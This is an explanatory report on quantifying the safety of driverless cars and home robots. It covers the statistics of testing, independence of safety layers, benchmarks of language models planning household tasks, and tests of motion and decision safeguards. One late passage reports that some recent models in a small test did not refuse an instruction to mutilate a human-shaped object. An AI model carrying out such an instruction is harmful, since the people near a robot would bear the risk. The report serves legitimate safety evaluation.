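Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that testing cannot feasibly confirm the very low failure rates required of aircraft and other life-critical systems. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once every ten billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years.

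They also examined a common shortcut, in which engineers fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because rarer bugs take longer to find.

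The best-known calculation for cars is in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which starts from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

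That figure is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a similar test for injuries would take only 161 million miles.

Derek Jones, a software researcher, objected on an engineers' mailing list that Kalra and Paddock's assumption of a 100-car fleet was arbitrary. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company could prove a car safe before mass use. He compared this with aviation, where regulators know from past statistics that most airliners have been safe but still have to decide whether a new type will be.

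The 10,000 home robots that 1X says it can build in a year would log three million hours in 75 days, so they could supply the evidence quickly. But the testing would happen in customers' homes, and the customers and their children would bear the risk.

### What fleets and simulators have added

Waymo has now driven nearly as far as the RAND minimum. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives its total as 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Even so, Clubic notes that Waymo has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Evidence about injuries is much stronger, and a study by an insurers' institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, as ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports. (A later section examines these comparisons.)

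The rule of three assumes that nothing changes, but fleet miles come from many software versions and several cities. The rule also leaves out everything engineers know about the design. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, addressed both problems with Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with test results. They assumed only a minimal prior belief and took the worst case consistent with it.

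In one example, engineers are 90% sure before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. They might believe this because the neural network is backed up by simple safety channels that don't use machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. The engineers then need 69 million miles of driving without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

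A car roughly as safe as a human driver would complete 69 million miles without a death about 47% of the time, while a car 100 times safer would almost always do so. A record with no deaths therefore roughly doubles the odds that the car is the safer kind, from 9:1 (90%) to 19:1 (95%).

A verified safety layer could cut road testing by about three quarters, but only if the engineers have good reason for their 90% confidence. If they are only 10% confident, the required testing rises to 476 million miles. Strigini, a co-author, says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident the engineers were beforehand.

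Software updates weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. Keeping the safety layer the same while the neural network changes gives engineers a reason to be more confident that each update is no worse. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that a new network also changes which failures the safety layer has to catch.

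Simulation can produce miles much faster than roads can, but simulating ordinary traffic wastes nearly all of them because crashes are just as rare there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then gives each crash less weight to compensate. If another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 trips on real roads but once in 10 trips in the simulator, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

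In the companion paper *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. They first checked the simulated traffic against Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The tests also exposed a bug that left the car stuck at a roundabout, and the developers fixed it.

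The result shows how much easier it is to prove that a system is dangerous than to prove that it is safe. A few thousand miles would have revealed Autoware's problems without any statistical technique. Testing a system that is as good as a human driver depends far more on the simulator's accuracy. In this test, the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, bypassing its cameras and other sensors, so the test could not detect a crash caused by a misread image. Homes are even harder to simulate, because nobody has data on ordinary behaviour in kitchens comparable to the data the researchers used to build their traffic.

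### Multiplying the layers

A robot's safety architecture offers another way round the testing problem, because engineers can test the parts separately. Suppose a home robot's model issues a dangerous command once every 100 hours, its safety filter misses one dangerous command in 100, and its hardware limits, such as weak motors and soft covers, fail to prevent an injury one time in 10. If these failures are independent, the injury rate is:

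1/100 per hour × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per hour

The model alone is very unsafe, but the robot as a whole injures someone only once in 100,000 hours. That rate is still ten times the target of one injury per million hours, and a fleet of 1,000 robots working four hours a day would injure someone every 25 days on average.

By the rule of three, a company testing the complete robot would need 300,000 hours without a failure to show the 100,000-hour figure. It could show the three separate figures with 300 failure-free hours for the model, 300 staged dangerous commands that the filter blocks, and 30 staged failures in which the hardware prevents injury. The confidence that all three limits hold at once is lower, but at least 85%. Layers therefore make a rare failure rarer and greatly reduce the testing needed to rule it out.

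As in the first section's formula, a tenfold improvement in any one factor has the same effect on the injury rate. Here, the rate would fall to one injury per million hours if the model issued a dangerous command only once in 1,000 hours, or if the filter missed only one dangerous command in 1,000. The choice depends on which factor is easiest to improve and verify.

Safeguards are usually easier to verify than the model. Confirming the improved filter figure takes 3,000 staged commands, which a laboratory can generate quickly, while confirming the improved model figure takes 3,000 hours of failure-free operation. The company would have to repeat those hours each time it retrained the model, whereas the filter would stay the same. However, the filter's test results carry over only if the new model makes similar kinds of mistakes, and a more capable model may make odder ones. Hardware limits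 are the easiest to verify, but making a robot too weak to hurt anyone also prevents it from lifting a full laundry basket.

There is also a case for making the filter as simple as possible. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that simple protection software might contain no faults at all, whereas nobody can expect this of driving software that relies on machine learning. A filter without faults cannot fail at the same time as the model, as long as its sensors work.

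### When one fault defeats two layers

The multiplication is only valid if the layers fail independently. Suppose that 20% of the dangerous commands come from a bad camera image, for instance because of glare from a window, and that the filter uses the same camera. It misses all of these commands and still misses one in 100 of the others. Its overall miss rate is now:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

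The robot now injures somebody about once every 4,800 hours, roughly 21 times as often as before, although neither the model nor the hardware has changed. A fleet of 1,000 would injure someone about every 29 hours.

Making the filter ten times more accurate on ordinary commands would lower the miss rate only from 0.208 to 0.201. A cheap distance sensor that does not depend on the camera would lower it much more. If the sensor caught nine out of ten of the commands that follow a bad image, the overall miss rate would fall to 0.028, and the robot would go about 36,000 hours between injuries.

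Even if a common cause such as a bad image produced only 1% of the dangerous commands, the injury rate would double. A test could find this problem, because the model issues 100 dangerous commands in 10,000 hours and a bad image would let about one of them past the filter. Such problems are much harder to find when each layer is very reliable. Butler and Finelli consider program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

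Experiments give good reason to doubt that versions of a program fail independently, even when they are written separately. In a test by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions processed a million inputs each and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A filter that uses geometry and its own sensor is more likely to fail at different times from the model, but engineers still have to look for shared power supplies, clocks and mountings.

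### Hazards without numbers

The layer calculation needs a number for each factor, and nobody has those numbers for semantic hazards. A designer can stage 300 commands that would drive an arm into a dummy, but cannot stage hazards that nobody has listed. In the knife handover, neither the filter nor the soft covers help, so the injury rate could be as high as the model's error rate. The calculated rate of one in 100,000 would then be misleading.

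Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on scenes based on hospital injury reports and on the physical limits of robots. The best models of the time identified the most likely injury in 92% of written descriptions. But when the models had to point to objects in a picture that were within a robot's stated limits, they chose ones that exceeded those limits in 39% to 75% of cases.

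Those are rates per test case, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult pictures. An injury rate per hour also depends on how often such scenes occur in a typical home, which no benchmark can determine. If a model mishandles one dangerous scene in ten and no safeguard catches the error, a home with one such scene every ten hours has a harmful event every 100 hours on average. A home with one every 10,000 hours has a harmful event every 100,000 hours.

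One reply is that companies can estimate how often these scenes occur. The American injury database that Jindal and colleagues used collects about 500,000 cases a year from roughly 100 hospitals, with a short description of each. It could show which household accidents are common, but it leaves out near misses and the new hazards that robots introduce. Supervised home trials could fill some of that gap, because dangerous scenes are much more common than injuries and so can be counted sooner.

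The calculation remains valid for the hazards it covers, and the others add to the total, but including them can change where the money should go. If semantic hazards cause one injury per 10,000 hours and everything else causes one per 100,000, a tenfold better filter for everything else would reduce injuries by only about 8%. Improving the model's understanding of the scene would prevent far more injuries.

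The most practical response is to remove the hazard, which requires no estimate of its rate. 1X does this by blocking cooking on its first NEO robots. A company could also stop its robot from picking up knives, medicines or hot drinks. The robot would still rely on its model to recognise a knife, but this is much easier to test than its judgement of every situation in which a knife might be dangerous.

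## Experiments on the model: do more capable models make safer plans?

A home robot that handles knives and hot drinks relies on its model to recognise when they are dangerous. Researchers test this by giving language models household tasks and checking their plans. So far, more capable models have completed more tasks safely, mainly because they complete more tasks of every kind. A few recent models also avoid danger much more often, but their developers have published too little for outsiders to explain why.

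### A danger the instruction does not mention

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as robot planners. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It could leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans carry out the harmless instruction, so checking only the instruction would not reveal that the first plan is unsafe.

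The researchers wrote each task in a formal planning notation, which lists the starting situation, the goal, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. Each task has two versions. The model receives the basic version, which states that a child is near the table. The second version adds a danger counter, which goes up if the robot puts the knife on the table while the child is nearby. The model never sees the counter, so it has to infer the danger from the situation.

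A program then runs the model's plan through both versions. The plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the counter stays at zero. The same plan always gets the same verdict, whereas a language model judge's verdict might vary between runs.

The collection, called DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks. A language model generated them from existing sets of household tasks, a database of social norms and the American hospital injury records described in the previous section. Automatic checks threw out 46% of the model's 33,728 attempts, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. Some of the dangers are social, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. For the main comparison, the researchers used 1,044 tasks that had proved difficult for a panel of seven models, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary chores.

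Zhang and colleagues measured three things. Planning ability is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal, safely or not. Safety awareness is the share for which the plan avoids danger, even if it would not work. Safe completion is the share for which the plan does both. To judge the safety of a plan that would fail, the program supplies whatever a step is missing. For example, if the plan leaves out opening the drawer, the program opens it and continues, so the model still gets credit for choosing the drawer.

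### Size helps planning much more than safety

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the best planner. It failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous one on 28.3%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its working plans was dangerous.

Eighteen of the models were open, meaning anyone can download and run them. They had between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Their planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while their safety awareness ranged from 38% to 57%. On average, a tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to planning ability but only 4.5 to safety awareness.

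The three measures are related by a simple approximation, which accounts for 99% of the variation in safe completion across all 23 models:

safe completion ≈ planning ability × safety awareness

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has a planning ability of 21.7% and a safety awareness of 55.7%, so the formula predicts that it will complete about 12% of tasks safely. The 405-billion-parameter version has a planning ability of 52.5% and a safety awareness of 52.0%, which gives 27%. The measured figures were somewhat lower, at 8.7% and 21.6%, but they grew in about the same proportion. The larger model was slightly worse at avoiding danger, but it completed 2.5 times as many tasks safely because 2.4 times as many of its plans worked.

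| Model | Planning ability | Safety awareness | Safe completion | Working but dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 45.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.7% | 55.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 21.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 28.3% |
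| GPT-5, highest reasoning | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 18.5% |

The last column, which is planning ability minus safe completion, matters most for injuries. The larger Llama model also produced 2.4 times as many dangerous plans that would work. A weak planner is less dangerous because a robot that can't work out how to pick up a knife can't leave it beside a child, although a failed plan can still cause harm if the robot carries out the first few steps before it gets stuck. A model that can plan nearly everything needs a safety awareness of about 69% to produce no more dangerous plans than Llama 3.1 405B did. Only GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that level.

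More capable models look better when we count dangerous plans per safe plan. Llama 3.1 70B produced about 1.5 dangerous plans for every safe one, DeepSeek with reasoning about 0.8, and GPT-5 about 0.2. This is the fairer comparison if owners want a fixed number of chores done. But if a more capable robot leads them to ask for many more chores, the total number of dangerous plans could still rise.

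The measure of safety awareness may also overstate the safety of weak planners, because a plan that does nothing or stops before the dangerous step counts as safe. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, produced a working plan for 0.5% of tasks but still scored 41.4% for safety awareness. Among working plans, the safe share rises from 29% for Llama 3.1 8B to 41% for the 405B version and 57% for DeepSeek with reasoning. Some of that rise probably also reflects planning ability, because the safe plan typically needs one more step than the dangerous one. When Zhang and colleagues checked their measure by hand, human reviewers agreed with its classification of all 50 plans they inspected.

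### Reasoning, training and noise

Three proprietary models had safety awareness between 71% and 81%, well above the rest. All three reason, meaning they work through a problem in text before answering, but reasoning can't fully explain their lead. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on in DeepSeek V3.2, planning ability rose from 51% to 99% and safety awareness from 46% to 57%. The gain in awareness is larger than a tenfold increase in size would bring, but DeepSeek's awareness is still far below GPT-5's. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 got worse at planning with reasoning on.

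Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods matter more than size. They extrapolate that an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match GPT-5's safety awareness, a figure that mainly reflects how little safety awareness improves with size. They can't say which methods work, because companies describe their safety training only in general terms and none documents any training for safe robot planning. OpenAI describes the same approach for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but GPT-5 scored 81.4% and GPT-5.1, which the researchers ran without reasoning, scored 54.5%. Because only three models scored high, the researchers call the pattern suggestive.

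Long plans mainly made planning harder, while safety awareness suffered more when the safe plan needed extra steps or the danger was social. Social dangers made up 16% of the tasks that were easiest for safety awareness and 43% of the hardest, although their plans were shorter on average. Unlike a spill or a burn, a breach of privacy does not change anything that a sensor could detect.

Irrelevant information also made the models less safe. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety awareness fell by 24 points. This is worrying for home robots, because a real kitchen offers far more irrelevant options than a task description does.

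### Single actions and whole plans

The DESPITE tests did not include questions about whether anything was dangerous. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) compared what models know about danger when asked with what they do when planning. The team, from Toshiba's research laboratory in Cambridge, tested nine models on household hazards such as fire, electric shock and dirty utensils.

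In the first test, a model received a description of a room and one action, such as wiping a stove burner, and had to classify the action as safe or dangerous. The burner might be hot in one room and cold in another. Half of the 1,000 cases were safe. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of the dangerous actions but rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, had the best overall accuracy at 92.6%.

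Gemini would be a poor safety check for a robot because it raises too many false alarms. If it had to approve each step of a safe 21-step plan, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly stop more than 99% of such plans at least once. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary steps, because the safe cases in the test closely resembled the dangerous ones.

In the second test, models had to write complete plans for 243 tasks, such as heating a slice of potato in the microwave. Each room held 96 objects and 12 potential hazards on average. A metal spoon might already be in the microwave, the nearest plate might be dirty and one of the potatoes might be past its date. The robot also had to leave the room safe, with the stove off and the fridge closed. Every task had at least one safe solution. A text simulator carried out each plan and counted the hazards.

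With no safety advice, Gemini completed 93.4% of tasks but only 35.8% safely. Qwen3-32B, which was best at judging single actions, completed 15.6% safely.

Compounding errors explain some of this drop. Qwen3-32B caught dangerous actions 91.8% of the time. A model that handles each hazard correctly at that rate would avoid all of them in only 36% of plans with 12 hazards. Without advice, 28% of Qwen3-32B's plans were free of hazards, so compounding accounts for most of its drop. For Gemini, the same calculation predicts 91%, but the measured figure was 37%. Gemini evidently could recognize the hazards but didn't avoid them when planning, perhaps because the first test included a safety reminder and asked directly about danger.

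Farag and colleagues then tried to get models to use that knowledge by showing them two example plans that avoided hazards, giving them written safety guidelines, or both. In the last version, the model also reviewed its own plan for hazards and revised it. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed both successfully and safely.

| Model | No advice | Examples | Guidelines | Examples and guidelines | Both, plus self-review |
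|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8% | 58.0% | 67.5% | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1% | 44.4% | 43.2% | 53.1% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 23.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.6% | 30.9% | 16.9% | 31.3% | 30.6% |

Examples helped all five of these models. Written guidelines nearly doubled Gemini's score but did almost nothing for the two open models. This is evidence that capability improves safety indirectly, because a stronger model can turn a general rule into the right action in a particular room. Self-review made GPT-5-mini's plans safer, but the share that achieved the goal fell from 80% to 61%, and the model's overall score dropped.

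These gains may be larger than they would be in a real home. GPT-5 wrote the guidelines as a summary of the hazards in the test, so they roughly described what the models had to look for. Guidelines for a real home would not cover unforeseen hazards, such as the lamp cord round the pitcher.

Even with examples, guidelines and self-review, the models on average left 57% of the hazards they met unresolved. They fixed 32% by a corrective action, such as washing a dirty plate, and avoided 11% by choosing another object. Gemini resolved about 70%. Most of its remaining unsafe tasks involved hazards it left at the end, such as an appliance still switched on. A simple device, such as a stove timer, could catch many of these without tracking the rest of the task. The hazards that other models ran into midway through a task are harder for an external device to catch.

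### Injuries, videos and physical limits

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test a model's understanding of physical danger more directly. The first version appeared in 2025 with a proposal for robot constitutions, lists of written rules that steer a robot's behaviour. A model can generate these rules automatically from real-world data. According to Zhang and colleagues, advanced commercial models failed 40% to 60% of that version's safety tests. CAPSafe's results on guidelines suggest that a constitution would help most in a robot whose model is already strong.

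The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, is the test of leading 2025 models by Jindal and colleagues introduced in the previous section. A typical written scene, based on a real hospital report, describes a three-year-old who has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the likeliest injury, judge how severe it would be, and say whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk. The best score was 92% for naming the injury and 74% for judging the effect of the action, which is the skill a robot needs more.

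Scores fell again when the researchers used video. They generated 287 clips of five to ten seconds, some leading up to an accident and others harmless. Accuracy at recognising the risk was 40% lower than on written scenes for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less. The models also had to name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. On average, Gemini's answer was within 0.75 seconds of the human raters'. Somebody walking at 1.4 m/s covers about a metre in that time.

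Such a model also takes time to answer, and small, fast models made more mistakes. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury, though the gap was narrower for Google's and Anthropic's smaller models. A monitor that takes a second to respond can cut a robot's safe speed by more than half, as calculated earlier, but a faster one may miss the hazard. Letting the small models reason for longer closed part of the accuracy gap but used up some of the time they had saved.

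Targeted training worked better. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 pictures, each with a physical limit such as a maximum load. They taught it to list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. A second round of training penalised it for pointing at forbidden objects. The resulting model broke the limits less often than every leading model they tested, even when those models could reason. Its reasoning became half as long, and its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

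This result is encouraging for developers because 200 examples cost far less than a model ten times larger. However, the training and test pictures came from the same process, so the model may have learned to answer this kind of question without getting better at physical safety in general.

### Newer Gemini Robotics models

Google DeepMind has since released two more models for what it calls embodied reasoning, which plan a robot's tasks and leave the movements to a vision-language-action model. The first, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, came out in April 2026. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post by the data-labelling company Labellerr, reports that Google's robotics models beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on video ones.

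Google claims larger gains for its successor, released in July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls it the company's safest robotics model. The paper reports that, in Google's own tests, the model followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than ER 1.6 and other frontier models did. It also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. The model picked out key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. For a robot pouring 50 ml a second, an error of that size means nearly 50 ml too much or too little.

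Google also introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for the planning model's role in the wider system. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that the benchmark measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. These tasks are closer to a home robot planner's job than answering multiple-choice questions about injuries.

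Google doesn't treat these results as a guarantee. In the model's official documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model in healthcare, transport or any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The company also cautions in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its feature for stopping a robot when a person enters the area is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system. By that standard, the model can supplement a certified emergency stop but can't replace one.

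### Written scenes, old models and missing safeguards

DESPITE and CAPSafe give models a perfect description of the room. A real robot has to work out from its cameras that the burner is hot or that a child is near the table, and the gap between written scenes and video in ASIMOV-2.0 suggests that it would do worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their failure rates as a lower bound for deployed systems, which would be right if the robot consisted of the model alone. But a deployed robot might also have a plan checker, a weak arm or a ban on knives. If these safeguards caught nine in ten of Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous plans, the rate would fall from 28.3% to 2.8%. The difficult tasks also raise the measured rates, so we can't say whether a real home robot would do better or worse than the benchmark.

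None of the three benchmarks includes motors either. A safe plan can still cause harm if the gripper slips, and a dangerous one may fail before it hurts anybody. The benchmarks also can't show how often dangerous scenes arise. That takes home trials, such as the robot maker Figure's trial in 30 homes, which a later section covers.

The models are also old for this field. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs in November 2025, and the strongest model in CAPSafe was again Gemini 3 Pro. Tests of newer models as robot controllers have begun, on a much smaller scale. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a toolkit for such tests and a trial of six models on four unsafe instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. The other two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not, so a recent model will not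 necessarily refuse.

Refusal is an easier test than DESPITE in one respect, because the danger is in the instruction itself. Even so, the best system on a 2024 benchmark cited by Zhang and colleagues rejected only 10% of detailed hazardous tasks. The newer models seem to have improved, but four instructions are too few to measure by how much. A model that refuses to damage a doll may also still overlook a danger that isn't in the instruction, such as a knife left on the table.

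Recent models can also fail at controlling movement. *LEASH* (2026) tested several frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on a simulated robot arm and then on a real one, with and without an added safeguard. GPT-6 Luna had moved the real arm so unpredictably in preliminary trials that the researchers tested it only in simulation, to protect the robot and its operators.

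## Experiments on the safeguards: the same model with and without them

The tests in the previous section compared different models with no safeguards around them. In each experiment below, researchers gave one robot model a set of tasks, then added a safeguard and repeated the tasks, so that any difference comes from the safeguard. Unsafe outcomes fell in every experiment, in some cases to zero, though the robots often completed fewer tasks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation.

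### A filter on an arm's movements

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a safety filter to π0.5, a vision-language-action model that drives a robot arm. The filter uses a control barrier function, the measure of remaining safety margin from the section on theory. This needs the position and shape of the obstacle, but the model receives only camera images and an instruction. The filter must also leave the arm free to touch whatever it has to pick up. The researchers' system, AEGIS, works as follows:

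1. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras measure the positions of points on its surface.
3. The software discards stray points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the rest. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.
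4. Twenty times a second, π0.5 proposes a movement, and the filter changes it only as much as is needed to keep the gap between the two ellipsoids from closing too quickly.

The team tested AEGIS on 16 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. They placed household objects either near the target or directly in the arm's path, which gave 32 set-ups, and ran each one 50 times with and without the filter.

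| Task group (400 runs each) | No collision, model alone | No collision, with filter | Task completed, model alone | Task completed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| All 1,600 runs | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

With the filter, the robot completed more tasks in three of the four groups, because the unprotected arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked the target. But it completed fewer of the long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that π0.5 rarely saw in training, such as high above the table, where it may behave erratically and never get back to the task. This has more chances to happen during a long task.

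The table counts collisions and completed tasks separately, so a run can count as a success even if the arm hit something. *STeP* (2026) uses a stricter measure, safe success, which requires the robot to complete the task without breaking any constraint. Hu and colleagues do not report safe success, but their figures set limits on it. Without the filter, it was at most 17.1%, the share of runs with no collision. With the filter, the two rates were 67.5% and 68.9%, which add up to 136.4%, so at least 36.4% of runs must have been both collision-free and completed. The filter therefore at least doubled the rate of safe success.

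With the filter, the arm hit something in 31.1% of runs, compared with 82.9% without it. The filter therefore failed to prevent roughly three in eight collisions, far more than the one in 100 in the earlier worked example. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the system picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the system misidentified the obstacle, misjudged its position or discarded too many of its points. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could still hit something.

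The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 2% of the control cycle. That figure excludes the time the vision-language model takes to name the obstacle, a delay that matters little for a milk carton but a lot for a child's hand. The researchers leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

The paper also reports tests of AEGIS on a real Franka arm, with two tasks and two obstacle layouts for each. The model hit the obstacles without AEGIS and avoided them with it. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so the tests show that AEGIS can work on a real arm but not how often it does.

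### Rules that apply while the model chooses

A movement filter corrects a command that the model has already chosen. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, step in earlier, while the model is choosing. They tested three models that steer a robot through a building and pick each step from a short list of actions, such as moving forward or turning. The method works like this:

1. An engineer writes a safety rule in a formal language. The robot might have to stay out of certain areas, avoid one area until it has visited another, or never go back into a room once it has left.
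2. The model receives the camera image and an instruction, such as "find the sofa", and gives each possible action a score.
3. A simple motion model predicts where each action would take the robot.
4. The software checks each prediction against the rule. The strict version rules out any action that would break it. The soft version raises an action's score according to how comfortably it satisfies the rule, so a bad action becomes less likely but remains possible.
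5. The robot picks from the adjusted scores.

Kapoor and colleagues compared both versions with the unprotected model and with a Simplex-style safeguard, which lets the model choose freely but replaces any choice that would break the rule with a harmless backup action, such as turning on the spot. They ran 200 episodes in simulated homes for each combination of model and rule. The table shows their results averaged over three models and three rules.

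| Safeguard | Runs that obeyed the rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Simplex-style replacement | 100% | 71.3% |
| Strict version | 100% | 73.9% |
| Soft version | 91.6% | 78.4% |

The strict version did slightly better than replacement because it uses the model's next-best action instead of a fixed one. The soft version lowered task success by only 2.5 points but broke the rule in about one run in twelve. That failure rate may be acceptable for a rule to stay off a rug, but not for a rule to stay away from a staircase.

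The lost tasks also matter less than they appear to, because some of the unprotected robot's successes came from breaking the rule. If rule-breaking and task success were independent, the unprotected robot would have completed the task without breaking the rule in about 62% of runs, compared with 73.9% for the strict version.

The software's perfect record shows that it can enforce a rule, which is easier than finding the hazard. The simulator supplied the exact coordinates of each forbidden area, whereas a real robot would have to know its own position and somebody would have to mark the areas. Random errors of about 1 cm and 1° per step in the predicted movement reduced compliance only slightly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly notes that any guarantee from such methods covers only the rule as encoded.

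The check adds only about ten microseconds per step, partly because it looks only a short way ahead and a slow indoor robot that can turn on the spot always has a permitted action left. Rules with deadlines are harder because a robot that must be back at its charger within ten minutes, for example, can obey the rule at every step until it is too far away to return in time. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach to such rules.

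### Safety by training on the same test

The main alternative is to train the model itself to be safe. The best-known method, SafeVLA, uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, with penalties for unsafe actions. Kapoor and colleagues ran SafeVLA and their own method on the same benchmark, which measures harm involving fragile and dangerous objects. A lower safety cost means fewer violations. FLARE, one of the three navigation models from their main experiment, has no such safety training.

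| Model and safeguard | Safety cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.192 | 82.0% |
| FLARE + strict version | 0.115 | 84.0% |
| FLARE + soft version | 0.155 | 79.0% |
| SafeVLA | 0.205 | 86.5% |
| SafeVLA + strict version | 0.015 | 82.0% |
| SafeVLA + soft version | 0.060 | 86.0% |

SafeVLA was no safer than FLARE here. This does not prove that the training failed, because the two are different models. A fair test would compare one model before and after training. With about 200 episodes per row, differences of two or three points in task success could be due to chance.

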